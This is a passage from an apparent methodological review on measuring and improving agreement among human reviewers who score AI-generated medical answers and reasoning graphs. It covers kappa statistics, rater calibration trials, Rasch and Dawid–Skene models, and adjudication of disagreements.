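Randolph's kappa has the same form as Cohen's kappa and AC1, (A − C) / (1 − C), but its allowance for chance depends only on the number of categories:

C = 1 / number of categories

Chance agreement is therefore 1/3 for the three-point scores and 1/2 for the yes/no verdicts, however often the physicians said yes. Reversing the formula gives the raw agreement:

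| Quality | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 83% | 93% | 94% |
| Relevance | 81% | 55% | 65% |
| Communicates risks | 49% | 62% | 64% |

For risks, the two sentence-based kappas differ (0.43 and 0.27) because they were calculated with different numbers of categories. The physicians agreed about equally often in both cases. At one point, the paper describes the whole-answer figure for risks as binary. If that is right, raw agreement on whole answers was also 62%, and the form made almost no difference to how often the physicians agreed.

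The whole-answer scores are not strictly comparable with the sentence scores, which use the same three categories but apply to a smaller unit, or with the combined verdicts, which also apply to whole answers but have only two categories.

Randolph's kappa, like AC1, is high when reviewers accept nearly everything. On the sentence form, average correctness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.98 for GPT-4's answers, 0.93 for Llama's and 0.99 for the physicians'. If those averages are close to the share of "correct" verdicts, reviewers who said "correct" at random at the same rates would agree about 94% of the time, as often as the physician reviewers actually did. On the whole-answer form, the average was the same for Llama's answers but lower for GPT-4's (0.92) and the physicians' (0.78), which left more room for disagreement. Much of the gain in agreement may therefore come from reviewers finding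 less to object to in single sentences, and the higher agreement doesn't show that they found the same errors.

Merging the categories can also hide disagreement, because a physician who chose "agree" and one who chose "partially agree" then count as agreeing, even if the second noticed a problem. Merging cannot lower raw agreement, but it can lower Randolph's kappa, because chance agreement rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If raw agreement were 60% and merging resolved none of the disagreements, kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

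### A change of form and a change of ranking

The scoring form also affected which answers seemed best. Physicians' answers scored lowest on correctness when reviewers rated whole answers (0.78) and highest when they rated individual sentences (0.99).

Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers of whole answers mistook length for quality, since the physicians wrote the shortest answers. Alternatively, the short answers may have left out something important. A reviewer scoring the whole answer can penalise an omission, but a reviewer scoring each sentence may miss it, because every sentence in an incomplete answer can be correct. The study has no independent answer key to show which scoring form was more accurate.

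### Three sentences instead of six

Scoring each sentence took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for scoring the whole answer. The physicians found sentence scoring more demanding but less frustrating, and they were about equally confident with both forms. Scoring three sentences instead of six would cut the time to about 230 seconds. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings from three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with ratings from all six.

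That correlation is inflated because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the scores of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at √(3/6), or 0.71, with the average of all six.

A small sample is also likely to miss a particular error. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three sentences will include it 38% of the time, and a sample of six will include it 75% of the time. Sampling three sentences can therefore give a reasonable estimate of a model's average accuracy, but three are too few to judge reliably whether a single answer is safe.

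The physicians also rescored six answers at the end of the study, which gives a rare measure of occasion variance. On the whole-answer form, they repeated their own verdict on risks only 47% of the time, no more often than they matched each other. Six answers are too few to settle the matter, but if this held in a larger sample, the disagreement about risks would come mostly from physicians' inconsistency, and debating their opinions would do little to reduce it. When rating correctness sentence by sentence, the physicians matched themselves 86% of the time and each other 93% of the time. In a large sample, they could not keep matching each other more often than themselves unless their standards drifted.

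### From sentences to edges

These results suggest scoring a reasoning graph's truth edge by edge and its completeness on the whole graph, though this is an inference because the physicians scored prose. A reviewer can check an edge such as "enlarged lymph nodes support sarcoidosis" largely by itself, like a factual sentence, but needs to see the whole graph to tell whether it has left out a diagnosis.

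The poor agreement on risks suggests that scoring whole graphs won't be enough to measure completeness reliably. Noticing a missing warning is much like noticing a missing edge, and the medical students who scored whole graphs for comprehensiveness barely agreed. Bologna and colleagues propose trying checklists of risks. A similar checklist for graphs would list in advance the findings, diagnoses and links that a complete graph of the case must contain. Reviewers would then answer yes or no for each item instead of each imagining a different ideal graph.

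Reviewers scoring a graph edge by edge should also see the neighbouring nodes and, for an extracted graph, the source text, just as the physicians saw the full answer around each highlighted sentence.

### Scale length, written benchmarks and the option to decline

*Does scale length matter?* (2009) compared nine-point and five-point versions of the mini-CEX (mini-clinical evaluation exercise), a form on which senior doctors score a trainee's consultation with a patient. Agreement was similar on both versions, but the nine-point scores were more accurate, a benefit that measuring agreement alone would have missed.

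Written descriptions of each level, a common remedy for vague scales, are not enough for some reviewers. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of how specialist dog handlers rate their dogs, found that a list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some raters and suggests that they may benefit from discussion and from examples of the different levels. A written definition was also not enough for the oncologist who had one for "insufficient information" but kept to usual practice.

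The evidence for supplying missing context is weaker because it comes from an association between missing information and disagreement in HealthBench, not from an experiment. A controlled test could randomly assign reviewers to judge the same edges with or without the source text.

The case for a "cannot judge" option rests mainly on reviewers' own accounts, such as that of the gastroenterologist who chose "comparable" for patients outside the specialty. The option also makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 20 of 100 edges, and a new option lets them decline 15 difficult edges, including 10 on which they disagreed. Raw agreement rises from 80% to 88% on the remaining 85 edges, although neither reviewer has changed a judgment. Researchers who offer the option should therefore report how often reviewers used it.

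### How frame-of-reference training works

*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes four kinds of training for people who score others' work. Rater error training warns raters about habits such as scoring leniently or letting a first impression affect every score. Performance dimension training explains the qualities listed on the form. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and remember what happened. Frame-of-reference training, the most widely studied, is meant to give all raters the same idea of what each score means.

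In a typical frame-of-reference session, the trainer explains each quality to be rated and describes what weak and strong work look like. Raters score an example on their own and compare their scores. The trainer then explains what score experts gave it and why, and the group discusses the differences. For a reasoning graph, the examples could be edges, including some that are true only of certain patients.

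Two meta-analyses found that this training makes scores more accurate, meaning closer to those of experts. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give the average effects as 0.83 standard deviations in the 1994 meta-analysis and 0.50 in the 2012 one. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second.

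The later and smaller estimate, from *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), deserves more weight because it draws on over four times as many studies as the earlier one. The paper also found that the benefit depended on how researchers defined accuracy. One of the measures that improved most reflects whether raters ranked people correctly on each quality, which is encouraging for studies that rank models.

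### Trials with medical examiners

Results from medicine are less encouraging. The largest trial, reported by Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, randomly assigned 171 doctors from 12 UK medical schools to a short frame-of-reference exercise or a control group. All had examined students or been trained to do so. In the exercise, doctors scored two videos of students, one good and one borderline, and saw an expert panel's score and reasons after each. They then discussed the videos for ten minutes. Both groups gave the same two test videos scores out of 27, the trained group after the exercise and the control group before it.

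The exercise did not make examiners agree more. The median distance from the group's average score was 3.02 points with training and 2.51 without, and the difference was not significant. However, Yeates and colleagues found that trained examiners were more likely to fail the borderline student, as the expert panel had. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they reported.

| | Trained | Control |
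|---|---|---|
| Failed the borderline student | 32 of 87 (37%) | 18 of 84 (21%) |
| Failed the good student | 10 of 87 (11%) | 5 of 84 (6%) |

Yeates and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence of better classification of borderline performances. But training roughly doubled the odds of a fail for both students (2.13 times for the borderline student and 2.05 times for the good one). The increase for the good student is not significant on its own, because so few examiners failed that student. Still, the results fit a general increase in severity at least as well as they fit better detection of weak performance. The panel's verdict is also open to dispute, because its 11 members gave the borderline student scores ranging from 10 to 21.

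A second positive finding is that, among outlying examiners, those who received training scored the borderline video closer to the group than those who did not, with a median distance of 3.02 points against 4.70. This comparison has a flaw. An examiner counted as an outlier if their first score was far from the average, and that score was for a practice video in the trained group but for one of the two test videos in the control group, which watched the test videos first. Control examiners could therefore qualify as outliers by being far off on the same score used to measure their performance, which would make the training look useful even if it had no effect.

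Yeates and colleagues note that earlier attempts also had limited success. One was a randomised trial of training for the mini-CEX, which assigned 31 clinic teachers to an immediate or a delayed workshop combining all four kinds of training. The teachers scored videotaped consultations at the start and four weeks later. The ICC rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the trained group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting, a difference that was not significant. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they scored trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and also found no significant effect.

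More training may work better, but the evidence is mixed. Yeates and colleagues report that six hours of training spread over three months moderately reduced variability in *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (Kogan, Dine and colleagues). *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found no consistent relationship between the duration of training and its effect.

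Two controlled studies of rater training had different results. Watari and colleagues gave physical therapists two 90-minute online discussions, and the trained group scored more accurately than a control group both immediately afterward and a month later. Raters who were already accurate did not benefit. Weitz and colleagues gave physicians a 90-minute workshop four days before scoring, which made them stricter but no more accurate.

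Reviewers' greater strictness after training matters when a study reports the share of wrong edges, because the estimated error rate would rise even if the graphs were the same. It matters less when a study compares models and the same reviewers score all of them.

The results may be weak partly because reviewers already have their own ideas of good work. *Workplace-based assessment* argues that training often disappoints because it teaches people to use a form and ignores what they already believe. Frame-of-reference training is meant to address those ideas, but a physician with decades of practice may need more persuading than a student who has never appraised anyone.

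### Ten shared cases before independent scoring

AI studies often describe a calibration session without testing it. In a study of fertility treatment, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), two specialists scored ten cases together and discussed any differences. Each then independently scored 600 chains of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written about 200 patients, without knowing which of three prompting methods had produced each one. They rated each chain from 1 to 5 for logical clarity, use of key information and clinical accuracy.

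The specialists disagreed on 0% to 12% of texts, depending on the quality and prompting method. Liu, Long and colleagues report that 88% to 100% of the specialists' scores were within one point of each other. The two ranges are exact complements, so "disagreement" almost certainly means a gap of more than one point, and a 4 against a 5 counts as agreement.

Reviewers can easily meet that standard when most scores are 4 or 5. The specialists never disagreed about logical clarity for one prompting method, where the average score was 4.56 with a standard deviation of 0.50. A mix of only 4s and 5s could have the same average and standard deviation. Two reviewers who used only those scores would never be more than a point apart, even if they scored at random.

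The study also can't show whether the ten shared cases helped, because it has no uncalibrated reviewers for comparison. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still agreed poorly after a 90-minute joint calibration session, but they might have agreed even less without it.

### Why before-and-after figures prove little

Measuring agreement before and after training can't isolate the effect of the training without a control group. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* had no such group, and reports that the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after rater training. Such a large rise probably reflects some learning, but practice with the form or a change in what the raters scored could also have contributed.

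Practice alone can improve performance. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested students' ability to recall events in a film before training, after training and a month later. Accuracy rose with each test regardless of which training the students had received, and one group had received none. Similarly, in the mini-CEX trial, the ICC rose more in the group still waiting for the workshop than in the group that had attended it.

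The mini-CEX researchers also compared scores for real consultations in the year before and the year after training, this time without a control group. The ICC rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the typical size of the error in a score hardly changed. With a constant error, an ICC can rise that much only if the variance between trainees more than doubles. The ICC may therefore have risen because the later trainees differed more from each other.

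The same problem could arise with graphs. If reviewers practise on 20 good graphs and then score 20 graphs of very mixed quality, their ICC will probably rise even if they learn nothing. Rescoring the same graphs avoids that problem, but reviewers may remember the discussion. The published agreement for *BrainTRACE*, which comes from a second round of scoring with a clarified rubric, has this weakness.

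### Agreement without accuracy

Training can also make reviewers agree on a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 100 edges present a risk factor as a direct cause, which is an error under the study's definition. One reviewer rejects all ten, the other accepts them, and both are right about the remaining 90. Their raw agreement is 90%, and their average accuracy is 95%. If a trainer then mistakenly tells both to accept risk factors as causes, their agreement rises to 100%, but their average accuracy falls to 90%.

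In an experiment by McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), reported in *Rater training*, raters who were taught about accurate scoring agreed more with each other but were no more accurate than a control group. Repeated scoring practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice scores improved it further. A calibration session that is mainly a talk about the rubric may therefore raise kappa without making scores more accurate.

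Researchers need some items with known answers to detect this. They could plant errors in a few graphs, such as a reversed edge or a finding the patient never had, and check how many each reviewer catches. Planted errors test accuracy only for the kinds of mistake researchers think of, so researchers should include subtle errors of the kind reviewers dispute.

### A calibration procedure

The evidence supports parts of the following procedure, but no trial described here tested the whole of it on reasoning graphs.

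1. Write down how to score known problem cases, such as a risk factor presented as a cause. The support for this comes from records of past disagreements, not from trials.
2. Choose practice graphs with clearly right, clearly wrong and borderline edges, and have experts outside the review team agree on a verdict and a reason for each edge. Frame-of-reference training uses such examples, and the meta-analyses support it as a package.
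3. Have reviewers score the practice edges alone before they see anyone else's verdict. McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment supports practice scoring. Thampy and colleagues also cite interviews in which examiners engaged less with an example when they already knew the experts' score.
4. Tell each reviewer the agreed verdict and the reason for it. The same experiment supports feedback. In those interviews, some examiners dismissed the experts' score when the reason for it was unconvincing, so a bare answer key may not be enough.
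5. Discuss the disputed edges and revise the rules where they are unclear. Trials have tested discussion mostly in combination with other steps. Thampy and colleagues think it is critical, but the trial by Yeates and colleagues included it and found no overall gain in agreement.
6. Have reviewers score new graphs alone, and measure both their agreement and their accuracy on planted errors. This step checks the training rather than adding to it.
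7. Fix the rules, have reviewers score the study's graphs independently, and calculate agreement before anyone discusses or changes a score. This keeps the published figure from describing a consensus instead of independent judgment.
8. During a long study, slip in some graphs that reviewers have already scored, and repeat the training if their standards have drifted. Kogan and colleagues' results give some support to spreading training over time, but the review by Thampy and colleagues found no studies of refresher sessions among those on general examiner training.

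Some programmes turn the sixth step into an entrance test. In *The application of integrating medical humanities education into emergency skill-training scenario simulation*, assessors had to reach an ICC of at least 0.8 on standard cases before taking part. Such a test can reveal a serious misunderstanding, but an ICC from a handful of graphs is very imprecise. A group might pass by luck, especially if it can retake the test, and reviewers who make the same error can pass easily.

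A team with enough reviewers could also test its own calibration session. It would randomly assign half the reviewers to attend before scoring a common set of graphs and half to attend afterwards, as Yeates and colleagues did. With only two or three reviewers, differences between individuals would hide the session's effect, so several teams would have to score the same graphs and pool their results.

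## Comparisons of methods for combining reviewers' scores

Even well-trained reviewers will disagree about some graphs, and whoever runs the study has to choose a method for combining their scores into one result. The choice matters most in small panels, where one reviewer can decide the outcome.

### Means, medians and votes

The mean uses every score and works well if reviewers make independent errors of similar size, but it is sensitive to a single extreme score. Three medical students scored the graph of esophageal achalasia 4, 3 and 1 for accuracy, which gives a mean of 2.7 and a median of 3. The median is the better summary if the student who gave the 1 misread the scale, but it leaves out the most useful score if that student was the only one to notice a serious fault.

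When errors are normally distributed, the median is also less precise than the mean, and the median of three scores is only slightly more precise than the mean of two. With two reviewers, the mean and median are the same. Both can also be higher for some graphs just because a strict reviewer skipped them.

The usual method for combining verdicts such as "accept" and "reject" is a majority vote. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), voting can work quite well when most people are accurate to a similar degree, but badly when most are inaccurate or their accuracy varies widely.

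Suppose 100 of 1,000 edges are wrong. Two generalists each reject 30% of the wrong edges and 2% of the good ones, while a specialist rejects 80% of the wrong edges and 5% of the good ones. If they err independently, different rules give these results:

| Rule for rejecting an edge | Wrong edges rejected (of 100) | Good edges rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reviewers reject it | 43 | 2 |
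| Any reviewer rejects it | 90 | 79 |
| All three reviewers reject it | 7 | 0 |
| The specialist rejects it | 80 | 45 |

The majority vote misses more than half of the errors, because the specialist's rejection stands only if a generalist also rejects the edge, and the generalists usually overlook the error. Rejecting every edge that any reviewer rejects catches 90 errors, but nearly half of the rejected edges are good. The true error rate is 10%, which the majority vote would underestimate at 4.5% and the any-rejection rule would overestimate at 16.9%.

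### Standardising each reviewer's scores

A simple correction for severity converts each score to its distance from that reviewer's own average:

standardised score = (score − reviewer's mean) / reviewer's standard deviation

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, corrected clinicians' ratings of 1,571 deliberately altered chest X-rays before averaging them. The correction removes differences in how strict each clinician is and how much of the scale they use.

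Standardising each reviewer's scores can mislead if reviewers score graphs of different quality. Suppose one reviewer scores only model X's graphs and gives them an average of 8, and another scores only model Y's and gives them an average of 5. After standardising, both models average zero, and any real difference between them has disappeared. Reviewers therefore have to score the same graphs, or at least a similar random mix.

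When a reviewer gives almost everything the same score, dividing by the standard deviation makes the few exceptions count too heavily in an average of standardised scores. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, Psychiatrist C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of 360 replies. If the other 28 scores had all been 4s, each would lie 3.4 standard deviations above C's average, while a 5 from Psychiatrist A would lie only about 1.7 above A's.

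Severity can also differ between criteria, as Psychiatrist C's did, so each criterion needs its own correction.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates graph quality, reviewer severity and the difficulty of each criterion together. *A short questionnaire to assess pediatric resident's competencies* uses it for trainee doctors. For graphs, the same formula is:

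log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − reviewer severity − threshold k

The left side is a logit, the logarithm of the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. The threshold lets some steps on the scale be harder than others. If the only scores are "accept" and "reject", there is one step, and its threshold can be set to zero.

Suppose a graph has a quality of 1.0. Faithfulness to the text is an easy criterion (−1.0) and completeness a harder one (0.5). A lenient reviewer has a severity of −0.5 and a strict one 1.0. The model then predicts these chances of acceptance:

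| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 92% | 73% |
| Completeness | 73% | 38% |

The reviewers are 1.5 logits apart on both criteria, but the gap is 19 percentage points for faithfulness and 35 for completeness. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the lenient reviewer's scores would not account for this difference.

Raters can differ greatly in severity. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, 55 people rated candidates for chief resident, and their severity ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 logits. For the same candidate and question, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 84 times the strictest rater's.

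The statistical model needs reviewers to score some of the same graphs. If one reviewer scores only model X's graphs and another only model Y's, an analyst could raise the quality of every X graph by one logit, raise the first reviewer's severity by one logit, and get exactly the same predictions. The analyst couldn't tell from the data whether X's graphs are better or its reviewer is more lenient. Graphs scored by both reviewers let the analyst separate the two explanations.

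Some pairs of reviewers can have no graphs in common, as long as a chain of shared graphs connects all the reviewers. In the earlier plan to score 80 graphs once and 20 twice, six reviewers could form a chain of five pairs, with four shared graphs per pair. Four graphs per pair would give only rough estimates of reviewers' severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) suggest three to five reviewers per output, as well as overlap across the whole set, in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

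The researchers applied the model to 15 reviewers' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Correcting for reviewers' severity changed the ranking of the sources, but it isn't clear that the new ranking is better. Most reviewers scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so differences in severity should have mostly cancelled out in the raw averages. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a joint version. A reviewer's estimated severity could then differ from source to source, so a justified low opinion of one source's summaries could be treated as strictness and removed from that source's score.

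*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, that all reviewers are equally consistent and that the order of scoring doesn't matter. Extensions such as the one in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* relax these assumptions, but they have more unknowns to estimate, and a study with three reviewers provides little data for that.

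Correcting for reviewers' severity also achieves little where severity is a small part of the disagreement, as in HealthBench and the medical students' scores for accuracy. It would matter much more for the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries.

The thresholds may be more useful than the corrected scores in such cases, because they show whether reviewers use the scale's steps in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a large hate speech study in which human raters chose among five answers on whether a comment called for genocide. The thresholds were out of order, so the study's designers merged the five answers into two. The same check could show whether reviewers of graphs treat "plausible" as a real step between "incorrect" and "correct".

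### Dawid–Skene step by step

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates without an answer key. For edges, it works as follows:

1. Take the share of reviewers who rejected an edge as the initial chance that it is wrong.
2. Use these chances to estimate the overall share of wrong edges and how often each reviewer rejects wrong and good edges. An edge with a one-third chance of being wrong counts as a third of a wrong edge and two-thirds of a good one.
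3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each edge is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

*DAiSEE* (2016) describes the same cycle for labels of students' engagement in videos. The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the estimates have settled at the rates in the earlier example, and the two generalists accept an edge that the specialist rejects. The chance of an edge being wrong and getting these verdicts is

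0.1 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.0392

The chance of an edge being good and getting the same verdicts is

0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0432

The chance that this edge is wrong is therefore 0.0392 / (0.0392 + 0.0432), or about 48%, although the majority accepts it.

If the team rejected only edges with a more than 50% chance of being wrong, its decisions would match a majority vote for every combination of these three reviewers' verdicts. The gain is knowing which accepted edges are doubtful. About 82 of the 1,000 edges would have this pattern of verdicts, and about 39 of those would be wrong. Rechecking the 82 would find almost as many errors as the majority vote caught.

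The 48% depends heavily on the specialist's error rate. If the specialist rejected 2% of good edges instead of 5%, the chance would be 69%, and at 10% it would be 31%.

### Why two reviewers are too few

Dawid–Skene has one unknown for the share of wrong edges and two for each reviewer. The data are the frequencies of each pattern of verdicts. These frequencies add up to 1, so one of them can be calculated from the rest.

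| Reviewers | Patterns of verdicts | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

With two reviewers, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well. The earlier estimate of 56 wrong edges from two physicians' rejections required assuming that neither physician rejects good edges, which reduces the unknowns from five to three.

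Three reviewers provide just enough frequencies to estimate the model, with none left over to test its assumptions. The model also fits equally well if "right" and "wrong" are swapped, so the analyst has to assume that reviewers do better than chance. Rare errors make reviewers' catch rates harder to estimate. If 1.6% of Patel's 1,783 edges are wrong, all three reviewers' catch rates would be estimated from about 29 edges.

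Dawid–Skene's most doubtful assumption is that reviewers err independently. Suppose 10 of 100 edges are wrong. Two generalists with the same training notice the same three errors, a specialist notices those three and five more, and nobody rejects a good edge. Dawid–Skene, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes as "a popularity contest for labels", starts close to the majority view and concludes that only three edges are wrong. It estimates that the generalists catch every error and that the specialist wrongly rejects 5 of 97 good edges. This solution fits the data perfectly, so the team could not detect the mistake from the verdicts alone.

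Planted errors avoid the problem, because the team knows which of those edges are wrong and can measure each reviewer's rates directly. Only the third step is necessary, and it works with two reviewers or even one. The rates will still be imprecise, since the estimated rate for a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The final calculation still assumes that reviewers err independently.

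### A direct comparison on chest X-rays

Fytas and colleagues tested several of these methods on expert medical labels. Two consultant radiologists marked findings on 650 chest X-rays as negative, uncertain or positive, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. Fytas and colleagues then measured how well automatic methods reproduced the final labels from the two consultants' labels. The table gives weighted kappa for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

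| Method | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if either radiologist says so | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| MACE | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Positive only if both say so | 0.21 | 0.57 |

MACE is a relative of Dawid–Skene that assumes a person either gives the true label or guesses from habit. Dawid–Skene's poor result is expected, because with three possible labels and two radiologists it must estimate 14 unknowns from only 8 independent frequencies. Dawid–Skene can do better with other data, as in *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), where its labels for sentences in online forums matched experts' labels more closely than a majority vote did.

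Majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.76 to 0.87 across four findings. Only two people voted, so they tied whenever they disagreed, and the researchers labelled every tie "uncertain". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for an "uncertain" label. When the researchers counted "uncertain" as a disagreement instead, kappa for atelectasis fell to 0.14.

When the two radiologists agreed, their shared label became the reference, so the comparison mainly tests how each method settles disagreements. The "either" rule did well because the senior radiologist usually sided with whoever had reported a finding. That makes sense if radiologists overlook findings more often than they imagine them. The equivalent rule for graphs would reject an edge if either reviewer does, which would suit reviewers who tend to overlook errors. It would work badly for the hospital discharge graphs, where most disagreements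 came from an unsettled rule about what counts as a cause.

A neural network did even better on atelectasis, with a kappa of 1.00, but it was trained on the senior radiologist's decisions. A team would therefore need adjudicated cases to train such a network before using it in place of adjudication.

### Adjudicating some disagreements

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. Of these, 29 had one grader, 43 had two, and 41 had three or more; the number wasn't reported for the rest. Some teams settled disagreements by discussion, others by voting, by passing the images round until everyone agreed, or by asking a senior clinician to decide.

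Adjudicating every case takes a lot of work, so some teams adjudicate only selected ones. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) had two physicians score 360 AI-written answers to clinical cases, each out of 24 points. The physicians gave different scores to 125 answers, usually by one or two points. A third physician adjudicated only the 18 answers with the largest gaps, of 3 to 8 points, and the third score replaced the mean of the first two.

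Adjudication could hardly have changed the main results. The ICC before adjudication was already 0.972 for one physician and 0.986 for the mean of two. Even if adjudication had moved all 18 scores by two points in the same direction, the average over 360 answers would have changed by only 0.1 points, whereas one model scored 6.7 points higher in English than in Polish.

Replacing the mean with a third score is questionable, however. If the physicians' errors are normally distributed and equally large, the gap between two scores does not predict how far their mean is from the right answer. A single new score would then have twice the error variance of the mean it replaced, and averaging all three would be better. A large gap is a useful warning if it comes from a slip, such as a missed line, but taking the median of the three scores would usually limit the slip's effect.

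Adjudicating only disagreements also misses errors that all the reviewers make. Of the 100 wrong edges in the earlier example, the two generalists would both reject 9, disagree on 42 and both accept 49. Even a perfect adjudicator who saw only those 42 would miss the 49 that both accepted. If the adjudicator also checked 50 random edges that both generalists had accepted, they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one error, which would alert the team to the problem.

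Some selection rules are worse. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, when an algorithm and a human grader agreed on an image that had no adjudicated grade, their grade became the reference. Any error they shared therefore counted as correct for both.

Another study of diabetic eye disease, *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, discarded any eye to which the three specialists gave three different grades, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists fully agreed on severity for only 2 of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

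### Discussion, Delphi rounds and deference

Discussion can find errors that a vote misses. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 images for diabetic eye disease, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had detected 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had detected 88.1% and missed the other 11.9%, which were identified only through discussion.

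The same three people produced both the votes and the consensus, so comparing them can't show by itself that the consensus was right. An algorithm that took no part in the discussions provides some outside evidence, although the researchers had tuned it on grades from a similar process. They measured how reliably it ranked images with disease above those without. When they gave it sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority grades. This suggests that the consensus reflected image details that the majority grades didn't.

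The discussions helped because specialists could point out tiny lesions or marks from a dirty lens and agree on a more precise boundary between grades. Reviewers of graphs could likewise point to the sentence that contradicts an edge or decide whether a risk factor counts as a cause.

But discussion also lets reviewers defer to one another. If two junior physicians give way to a senior one, the result looks unanimous but is one person's opinion, and the benefit of averaging is lost.

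Delphi rounds are meant to reduce this risk. Reviewers score alone, see an anonymous summary of the group's scores and often its reasons, and then score again. Anonymity hides seniority, but the summary still shows what the majority thinks, and the only reviewer who noticed an error may change their score to match. If rounds share only scores, reviewers also can't show each other what they missed, which was the main benefit of the retina specialists' discussions.

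A sensible compromise would be to circulate anonymous reasons before anyone sees the group's scores. None of the comparisons described here tested Delphi rounds, so this suggestion is based on how the methods work, not on trial results. Whichever method a team uses, it should keep the original independent scores. If one person's original verdict nearly always prevails, even on planted errors that the person missed, the others are probably deferring to that person.

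### Two physician groups and the same eleven models

All these methods combine the scores of one panel, and a different panel might rank the models differently. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected data that could test this. Two separate groups of Chinese physicians judged answers from the same 11 models to 250 cases, using 30 yes/no criteria per case, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the second had 45, none of them residents.

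The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of agreement on acceptances and agreement on rejections. Agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. But they don't report how each group would rank the models, so the study doesn't show whether the disagreement would change the rankings.

The ranking of models could stay the same even if the two groups disagreed often. Each model has 7,500 pairs of verdicts. If the groups disagreed on 1,500 of them, and each group accepted 750 that the other rejected, the model's pass rate would be the same in both groups. If one group accepted 900 of the disputed items and the other accepted 600, the pass rates would differ by 4 percentage points. The ranking would still be the same if every model's pass rate shifted by that amount. It can change only if one group is relatively harder on particular models.

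This could easily affect models with similar scores. In the benchmark's main results, which come from an automated grader, four mid-ranked models are within one point of each other on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.2 leads by about five points, so its position is probably safer. Publishing each model's pass rate for each group would show whether any rankings change.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues also examined two cases with very low agreement. In one, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Physicians' agreement was 0.253 on one model's answer to this case and 0.921 on another's. The disputed answer gave sound general advice but left several required details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, and physicians differed over whether that met the criteria. A written rule on whether implicit advice counts would address the cause of the disagreement, whereas adding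 physicians would show which interpretation is more common.

### The full spread or one verdict

A combined score hides how much reviewers disagreed. With five reviewers, an edge passes a majority vote whether three or all five accept it. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues criticise the usual search for consensus because it treats disagreement as error, and they model the differences between annotators instead. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging their psychiatrists' scores for a similar reason.

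Publishing every score also lets readers check the result, as they can with Rosenbaum and colleagues' tables. A hospital with stricter standards could apply its own rule to the same scores.

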